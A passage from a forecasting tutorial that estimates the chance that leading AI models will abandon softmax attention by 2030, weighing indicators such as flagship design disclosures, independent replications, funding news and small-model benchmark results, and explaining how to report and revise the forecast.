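| One of the top five developers publishes the design of its best model, and fewer than half of the mixing layers use softmax attention | 4 | 47% |
| A group with no stake in the result confirms a challenger's advantage in a controlled comparison above 100 billion parameters | 3 | 40% |
| A major chip maker sells a processor designed for the challenger's layers | 2.5 | 36% |
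| A leading developer that had adopted a hybrid goes back to softmax attention in every layer | 0.5 | 10% |

The wording has to be this exact because Kimi K3 is already "built mainly without attention" by version A's rule. A looser first sign might have appeared before anyone started watching for it. "Chips designed for the challenger" is loose too. Moonshot AI reports that K3 designed a chip for a tiny model with K3's architecture in a 48-hour run, but that chip exists only in simulation and shouldn't count.

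The ratios can't simply be multiplied. If a flagship has already switched, other groups will hurry to repeat the result, so a successful replication is less surprising and might have a ratio of only 1.3. That would raise the forecast from 47% to 54%, whereas the full ratio of 3 would raise it to 73%.

A large ratio doesn't by itself make a sign worth watching, either. Suppose some event would occur in 10% of the futures where A comes true and 1% of the others. Its ratio is 10, but it has less than a 3% chance of happening, so watching for it would change the forecast by only three percentage points on average, compared with 13 for the flagship sign.

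### Signs that should barely change it

Funding rounds and founders' statements are common whether or not a challenger is about to win, so each one is weak evidence. An article in Transformer quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that it is now "back to the age of research". The same article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Giving a statement like this a likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises the forecast from 18% to 20%. Applying that ratio separately to ten such announcements would raise it to 37%, so the forecaster should treat a run of similar news as one piece of evidence. The forecaster should include any effect of the funding on research in the estimate of the first step.

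Small benchmark wins deserve the same caution. Live Science reports on BDH-CQ, a "post-transformer" model with 150 million parameters that solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. A small OpenAI model scored slightly higher at about 11 times the cost. BDH-CQ's result is good for its size, but many models score much higher, and the claim that it would improve with size comes from its developers. The Indian Express' *What is HRM-Text, a new frontier-level AI model built from scratch* (2026) describes a recurrent model with a billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens. "Frontier-level" is the company's own description. Either model would matter much more if its advantage held at a hundred times the size.

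Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* shows why the replication has to be independent. A company called Subquadratic claimed to have stopped attention's compute from growing quadratically with text length, then conceded that it hadn't trained its model from scratch. An outside evaluation supported some of its figures, including near-perfect retrieval from texts of 12 million tokens. The product may well be useful, but the evaluation tested the model's capabilities, and the claim that its compute grows only linearly remained unverified.

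### Reporting the result

A single figure of 18% looks more precise than it is. Setting the two most influential inputs to the bottom of their ranges gives 9%, and setting both to the top gives 31%, so "18%, with a plausible range of 10% to 30%" is a fair report. The range shows how far reasonable assumptions can move the answer. The 18% is still needed because a Brier score requires a single probability.

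The forecast should also come with its resolution criteria and a date for review:

> The Version A forecast, dated December 2026, is 18%, with a plausible range of 10% to 30%. It resolves by the softmax-attention rule for the top five developers on Arena's text ranking on 31 December 2030, with undisclosed designs counted as attention-based. The next review is on 31 December 2027, or as soon as a listed sign appears.

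The review should lower the forecast even if nothing happens. With three years left and the same yearly hazard, the base rate falls from 30% to 23%. If nobody has shown a better challenger by then, and the original 35% was spread evenly over the period to the end of 2028, the chance of seeing one in the remaining year is about 20%. With the other two steps unchanged, the pooled forecast falls to 12%. The forecaster should publish the new figure beside the old one, with the inputs for both, so that readers can see whether the change came from the passage of time, new evidence or a change of judgment.
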